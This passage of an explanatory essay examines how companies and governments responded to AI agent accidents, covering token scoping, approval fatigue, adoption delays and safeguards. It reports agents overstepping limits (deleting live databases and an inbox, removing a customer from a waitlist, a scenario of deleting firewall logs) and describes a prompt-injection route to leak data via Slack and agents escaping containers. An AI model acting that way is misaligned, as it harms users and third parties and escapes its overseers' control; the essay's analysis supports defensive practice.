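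Railway did less to limit what agents can access. Abdelwahab promised to take another look at how customers create tokens, but announced no new kind of token. In the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer called dimau asked for a token that would let an agent read the live system without changing it. In the accepted answer, someone not marked as staff wrote that Railway had no read-only tokens and recommended instructing the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive, as Lemkin and Yue had tried.

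The answer also pointed to Railway's connection service for AI tools. The customer chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent gets a short-lived token and a fixed set of actions. Abdelwahab wrote that this made it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can still misuse an action it has permission to take. The service avoids leaving long-lived tokens on a customer's computer, where PocketOS's agent found one. Customers who switch to it still need to delete their old tokens.

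The data platform Snowflake has addressed excessive access more directly. Its *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), published on 3 September, describes a limit on what an agent can do on a user's behalf. The agent can do only what both the user's permissions and the limit allow. For instance, if an analyst can read and delete sales records, an administrator could limit her agent to reading them without removing her own permission to delete them.

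A control like this would have helped Amazon, whose Kiro agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it. Snowflake's announcement does not mention Amazon or any other accident, so the feature may not be a response to one. The feature protects only companies whose administrators set the limit, and it can't stop an agent from misusing access the limit allows.

### More contained alternatives to OpenClaw

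After OpenClaw became popular, larger suppliers offered agents they presented as safer for businesses. Axios reported in March 2026 that Perplexity had pitched its products as a more secure alternative, while Nvidia said NemoClaw could make OpenClaw itself more secure and reliable. OpenClaw's reputation gave them a selling point, but Axios reported no tests of how much safer these products were.

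Anthropic's Dispatch lets people use a phone to reach Cowork, Anthropic's work agent, on their own computer, so they have less reason to rent a server, switch off its checks and leave a control panel open. But Cowork works directly with the user's files and tools. If it has permission to delete files, it could still repeat the mistake OpenClaw made with Yue's inbox.

Perplexity's offer has a similar gap, since one agent it previewed runs on a Mac and can access local files. Unlike a hobby project, an established supplier can be held to a contract, but a contract doesn't stop an agent from changing the wrong file.

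Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), briefly assesses NemoClaw in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). It describes NemoClaw as a more secure version of OpenClaw but warns that some limitations remain. Standard methods for giving agents narrow, role-based permissions are still in development, so it is hard to tightly restrict what agents can do or see. IMDA also warns that isolating OpenClaw in a basic software container may not be enough, because the container shares parts of the underlying system and an agent can escape from it.

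### Restrictions and advice from governments

China's official response to OpenClaw was the strictest. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, says that several had to tell their superiors about existing installations so that these could be checked for security and possibly removed. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company network. Other notices required only prior approval. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026).

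These notices come closest to the monitoring that mattered for airlines, because they included a way to find and remove installations. It is less clear whether hobbyists' accidents prompted them. Bloomberg linked them to OpenClaw's unusually broad access to private data, and Beijing had long treated data as a national security issue. Meanwhile, cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering multimillion-yuan subsidies to startups that used the software.

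Companies outside the state sector could use other Chinese advice. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank separately warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

On 1 May, the same day that Railway announced its delay, six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance, according to the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It uses invented scenarios and names no real accident. In one scenario, a malicious employee asks an update agent to install a patch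 and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because it has permission to.

Many of the recommendations would have helped Lemkin, Yue or Crane, but this doesn't show that the agencies learned from their cases. Giving every account as little access as possible is an old security principle, and the agencies themselves advise companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. The PocketOS deletion happened only a week earlier, probably too late to influence a document that six agencies had to agree on.

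IMDA's case study, published on 14 May, has a clearer connection to hobbyists, because it attributes OpenClaw's lack of security testing to the software's origin as a hobbyist's vibe-coding project. It notes that a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April, including over 100 rated high and over ten rated critical. IMDA drew on the experience of companies that had experimented with OpenClaw, including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent, and the case study lists China's March guidance among its references. A company that read the 11-page document could therefore learn from the experience of several other organisations.

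Of the early failures in the table, IMDA names only the malicious skills, citing Koi Security's count. The other recommendations match a failure without mentioning it:

| Early failure | Advice from IMDA | Joint guidance from CISA and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious OpenClaw skills | Use only trusted skills, such as those with public code and a known publisher | Allow only approved tools and check them regularly |
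| Yue's lost instruction to wait | Enforce approval through software where possible | Require a person's approval before an agent deletes critical records |
| Open control panels | Tighten OpenClaw's permissive default settings | Use strong authentication and safe defaults |
| Replit's shared database | Keep OpenClaw out of core production systems | Test agents in an isolated environment before they reach production |
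| PocketOS's stray token | Keep credentials away from the agent and make tokens short-lived | Replace long-lived credentials with ones that expire after the job |

IMDA's advice about approval is the closest match to an early failure. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction, much like Yue's explanation of her own accident. It also suggests testing OpenClaw by asking it to clean up a folder and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. The officials may well have had Yue in mind, although the document doesn't mention her. IMDA gave only general advice about the open control panels.

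Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets up inspections. If the airline findings apply to AI agents, this advice will change companies' practices less than monitored rules would. It may still help security managers who want to restrict agents, because they can cite six national agencies instead of a stranger's post about a lost database.

Officials have also begun to use small real accidents to illustrate their warnings. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a gym-booking agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to achieve what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The agency connected the case to its earlier warning that agents may take shortcuts their users did not intend. The harm was small, but it happened to a real person, unlike the harms in the guidance's own scenarios.

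### Whether safer products encourage wider access

A company that buys a safer agent may give it more access or start using it sooner, and so lose part of the safety it gained. Road-safety researchers call this kind of behaviour risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster.

Replit widened its agent's access as it added controls. The September 2025 update that introduced plan mode also let the agent work on many more kinds of existing software and let large companies buy Replit through Google's cloud marketplace. In February 2026 Replit (2026) gave the agent access to logs from live apps so that it could fix errors using production data. In July Replit (2026) announced that once users connected the messaging service Slack, the agent could read their private conversations and send messages as them.

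An agent with this access can't delete the live database, but it could leak private data. A stranger could type hidden instructions into a form on a live app, and an agent that reads the entry while investigating an error might obey them and send the data to someone through Slack. That agent would meet all three conditions in Willison's rule of thumb. Replit's announcements don't show that the safer database led the company to widen the agent's access. Replit may have added the features anyway, because customers wanted them or competitors offered them.

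The business versions of OpenClaw were meant to speed up adoption. Axios described suppliers as hurrying to make its abilities "more palatable to businesses", and better security was part of what they were selling. A more contained product can also increase interest in a less contained one. According to Axios, attention to Cowork in January drew more users to OpenClaw, which had minimal guardrails. Durkin, whose company sells release tools, told Axios that the engineering teams using AI most aggressively were having more security incidents and failed software releases, but he gave no figures.

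If a control makes companies feel safe enough to run more agents, they can lose some of the safety they gained, and how much they lose depends partly on the type of control. Suppose 1,000 agents have permission to delete live data, and ten of them do so by mistake each year. A warning screen that prevents 80 per cent of these deletions would reduce the number to two. If companies then ran 5,000 agents, it would return to ten, though they would also get more work from their agents. If companies instead removed the permission to delete, and the restriction worked, even 50,000 agents would cause no such deletions, but they could still leak any data they had permission to read.

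By this reasoning, Replit's separate databases should hold up better than Railway's delay as companies use more agents. The delay relies on someone reading an email within 48 hours. A company whose agents delete old test volumes every day would receive so many of these emails that its staff might stop opening them.

IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs autonomy and broad access to be useful. It asks users to take on the added risk deliberately, not by overlooking a default setting. Replit's Slack feature partly meets this standard, because the agent can't read anything in Slack until the user connects their account. After that, it can search every channel and private conversation the user can access, far more than most coding tasks require.

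## When a delay reduces harm and when it only moves it

A company that keeps agents away from live data for a year will have no agent accidents there during that year. Whether it has prevented harm or only postponed it depends on what happens once the agents start work. A simple model helps to separate the two. For each year:

expected harm = deployments × chance of a serious failure per deployment × harm per failure

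The total is the sum over all the years. A deployment here means one agent with access to a live system.

### A five-year example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose companies have 1,000 deployments, each with a 4 per cent chance of a serious failure every year. One unit of harm is the harm done by an average failure today.

| Case | Years of use | Yearly chance of failure | Harm per failure | Failures in five years | Total harm | Harm per year of use |
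|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5 | 4% | 1 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| One-year delay, same practice | 4 | 4% | 1 | 160 | 160 | 40 |
| Delay that halves the chance | 4 | 2% | 1 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Delay that halves the chance for two years | 4 | 2%, then 4% | 1 | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Delay with same practice but wider access | 4 | 4% | 1.25 | 160 | 200 | 50 |

If companies delay using agents for a year without changing their practices, they only postpone 40 failures. The total is lower because the count stops after the fifth year. They still have 40 failures for every year they use agents, and one more year would bring them to 200. They also lose a year of the agents' work, which the model leaves out.

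If companies use the delay to halve the chance of failure, they reduce harm, because every year of use becomes safer. If they slip back into old habits after two years, they lose half of that gain. If agents have wider access by the time companies adopt them, so that each failure does 25 per cent more harm, the delay does not reduce total harm over the five years, and each year of use does more harm than it would have without the delay.

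Three conditions in the table determine if a delay helps: whether practice improves during it, whether the improvement lasts, and whether agents gain access faster than safeguards improve. The table leaves out a fourth condition, whether companies adopt agents gradually or all at once, because it has all 1,000 deployments start on the same day.

Nobody knows the real figures. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often disagree even on how to measure how often single agents fail. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly shows the direction of change, and much of it comes from software developers, who adopted agents early.

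### Whether practice improves during the delay

Knowing about other people's failures doesn't seem to make developers check their own agents more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading password files. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none.

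Heavy users may hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some developers may approve quickly because their agents can reach only a test copy, although developers who worried more about the risks were no more likely to use safeguards. The question also covered problems as minor as passwords left in generated code, so the survey can't show whether anyone had learned from the Replit incident.

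A company can also become safer during a delay without learning anything, because the products improve. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action by default. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began switching new sessions on several of its plans to "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one routine approval request changed partway through a coding session to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

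Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had no live data to lose. An engineer responsible for a customer database would probably be more careful. But even someone who caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would miss almost half of them.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was as serious as deleting live database records, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

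These results complicate one rule that the Replit deletion supported, that software should enforce an approval step. Suppose every failure in the five-year example began with a command that a check could have stopped. If companies used the delay to add a human approval step that caught 13.6 per cent of those commands, failures would fall from 160 to about 138. An automated check that caught 89 per cent would leave about 18. A company that spends a year writing a rule that people must approve everything may gain much less than it expects.

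### Whether the improvement lasts

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

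Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This can be a sensible response to better agents. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Stepping in works better against slow mistakes than fast ones, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply technical context or corrections, or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean people catch more dangerous actions. The most experienced users in the data had also reached 750 sessions within about five months, so they may have been unusually keen on agents from the start.

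By August, Anthropic had become more critical of manual approval. Users approved 97 per cent of requests, which the company took as a sign that many were clicking without reading. But a careful reviewer would also approve most requests, because most commands are harmless. The experiment gives better evidence of declining attention, because testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

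Users themselves were also loosening permissions. By June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules covered practically any command.

Reviews of finished code show a similar change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 28 per cent of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42 per cent in the latest tenth. Their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

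Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, approving more of it was reasonable. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) give more direct support for habit. Participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry.

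These habits develop through use, so a company can't avoid them by waiting. Its staff may be attentive on the day a ban ends, but then, like everyone else, they will see hundreds of harmless requests. The fading improvement in the five-year example is therefore plausible if the improvement depends on people's attention.

A company could have its agents ask for approval only on larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 3 per cent of requests to approve individual actions, but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. Fatigue doesn't affect automated checks, and auto mode blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. Denying an agent's account permission to delete should stay at least as effective over time, provided that nobody expands the account's permissions for convenience.

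Studies of other industries suggest that after an organisation has an accident, its attention to safety fades over time. No study has tracked whether companies that became cautious about agents after someone else's accident stayed cautious once they were running their own agents.

### Whether access grows faster than safeguards

Agents can increasingly change things as well as read them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that let agents act, for example by editing files or sending email, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of all tool use. The rise came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. What an agent might do with one of these is harder to predict than what it might do with a tool that only books meeting rooms.

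Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, estimated use from downloads and could not see whether anyone ran the tools. Software development accounted for 90 per cent of downloads, so the trend may look different at an insurer. Most of the action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

Anthropic's findings from a sample of almost a million actions by its customers' agents were more reassuring. About 80 per cent of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude made these estimates from limited context, and Anthropic found that it often overestimated human involvement. People were involved in 67 per cent of actions on the more complex tasks, compared with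 87 per cent on the simplest ones.

Safeguards are improving too, even against prompt injection. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried 72 attacks ten times each. Anthropic reported that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with automatic review, was 5.83 per cent.

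The testers had designed the attacks around an older Claude model, and real attackers would adapt to the newer ones. But a company that waited until summer 2026 could buy much better protection than was available when OpenClaw appeared, if it chose the right product and left the protection on.

It is unclear whether access or protection is growing faster. Stein counted downloads of tools, while Trajectory Labs counted successful attacks, and neither figure can be converted into harm per failure. The Agent Incident Registry can't be used to settle this either, because it has no data on how much access the agents' tools had. In the five-year example, a 25 per cent rise in harm per failure was enough to cancel the benefit of a one-year delay. Nobody could detect a rise of that size from the published data on agents.

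### Gradual or all-at-once adoption

The pace of adoption after a delay matters because companies learn some lessons only by using agents. Suppose companies learn in the first year of use how to halve the chance of failure. If all 1,000 deployments start together, they cause 40 failures in the first year and 20 in each of the next three, or 100 in total. If companies start with 100 deployments and add the other 900 a year later, they have four failures in the first year and 60 over the next three, or 64 in total. These figures are also invented, and the reduction depends on companies learning as much from 100 deployments as they would from 1,000. Companies would also go without the other 900 agents for a year.

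Economists have reached similar conclusions about whole societies. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time. They find that gradual adoption is best, typically slow at first and then faster. Companies may adopt faster than this because others, such as PocketOS's customers, bear some of the damage.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning about a technology by doing, as people use more of it, from learning by waiting, as its effects appear over time. They propose a cap on how far a company can expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Unlike a ban, the cap allows some learning by doing. They prove that this cap gives the regulator the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how much companies have learned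 or exactly what they want.

The proof assumes that nobody can scale a technology back once it has spread. A company can normally switch off an agent, which weakens the case for caution, but doing so becomes harder once the company has rebuilt its work around agents. Deloitte's survey of American managers found that 31 per cent expected to have redesigned at least half of their business processes around agents within two years, and 74 per cent within four.

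The same survey suggests that companies are at different stages of adoption. In spring 2026, 42 per cent were testing a few agents or had a few deployments, and 43 per cent were expanding them across departments. But everyone in the survey was at least piloting agents, so it can't show how fast companies move after a ban. Programmers have adopted agents quickly. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

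Pogorelec reports that among large companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46 per cent had security, privacy or compliance problems. A quarter reported losing visibility or control of agents' permissions, or losing track of them. The article gives no figures for slower companies, so speed may not have been the cause.

A company that adds agents gradually can still face a sudden change if its supplier alters them all at once. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August, the new setting applied to new sessions on several plans unless users or administrators had already chosen another. Large business customers kept their old default for the time being so their administrators could review the change. Anthropic's tests suggest most users became safer, but a mistaken default would spread just as quickly. Stein also warns that many agents run on the same models, so one faulty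 update could cause failures in many organisations at once.

### What a company loses by waiting

Companies that wait also give up the chance to learn from their own small failures, and the study of rocket launches suggests that such lessons can last for years. Gans (2024) raises a similar objection about society as a whole in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If harms appear only when people use AI, delaying adoption also delays their discovery. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

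An invented example applies the argument to one company. Suppose that an agent would earn the company $1 million a year, but there is a 40 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would cost $3 million a year. The expected result of the first year is a loss:

$1 million − 0.4 × $3 million = −$0.2 million

However, the company also learns in the first year whether the flaw exists. If it does, the company stops using the agent. If it doesn't, which is 60 per cent likely, the company earns $1 million in the second year. The expected result over two years is therefore a gain of $0.4 million. If the company could not stop using the agent, it would expect to lose another $0.2 million in the second year, for a total of $0.4 million.

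Now suppose the company waits a year and watches others. If their experience is certain to reveal the flaw, the company avoids the first year's risk and can expect to gain $0.6 million in the second year, so waiting is better than trying the agent. If their experience would reveal the flaw only half the time, the company will sometimes adopt a flawed agent because it has heard nothing bad. Its expected gain falls to $0.2 million, and trying the agent is better. With these figures, waiting is better only if other companies' experience would reveal the flaw more than three times in four.

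This probability will vary with the type of failure. PocketOS published enough detail for any company to search for stray tokens without first losing a database. A company will find it much harder to learn from others' failures how its own staff will behave after their five-hundredth approval request. Gans makes a similar point about laboratory tests, which work less well when AI's effects depend on how people respond to it.

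In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to the scale of adoption, so a small trial reveals little. That assumption seems too pessimistic for permission problems, because a single agent can reveal that an account has too much access. It is more realistic for failures that arise only when hundreds of agents interact.

Wu and colleagues found some evidence that developers learn from their own agents' mistakes. Of those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63 per cent wanted agents to check in when costs exceeded expectations, compared with 20 per cent of other developers. Those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked were also more likely to want it to check in before departing from a plan. But there was no clear link of this kind for risky or destructive commands, where the lesson would matter most.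 The survey recorded what developers wanted, which may differ from what they had set up.

A trial without failures can do harm by making people overconfident, as weeks of success on a practice inbox did to Yue. A company could avoid this by creating small failures on purpose. It could copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally showing staff a dangerous command that will not run, then recording who approves it. It could also ask an agent in a test copy to do something its permissions should prevent. Neither exercise puts live data at risk, so a company can do both while it still bans live access. No published study has compared companies that used a delay in this way with companies that only waited.
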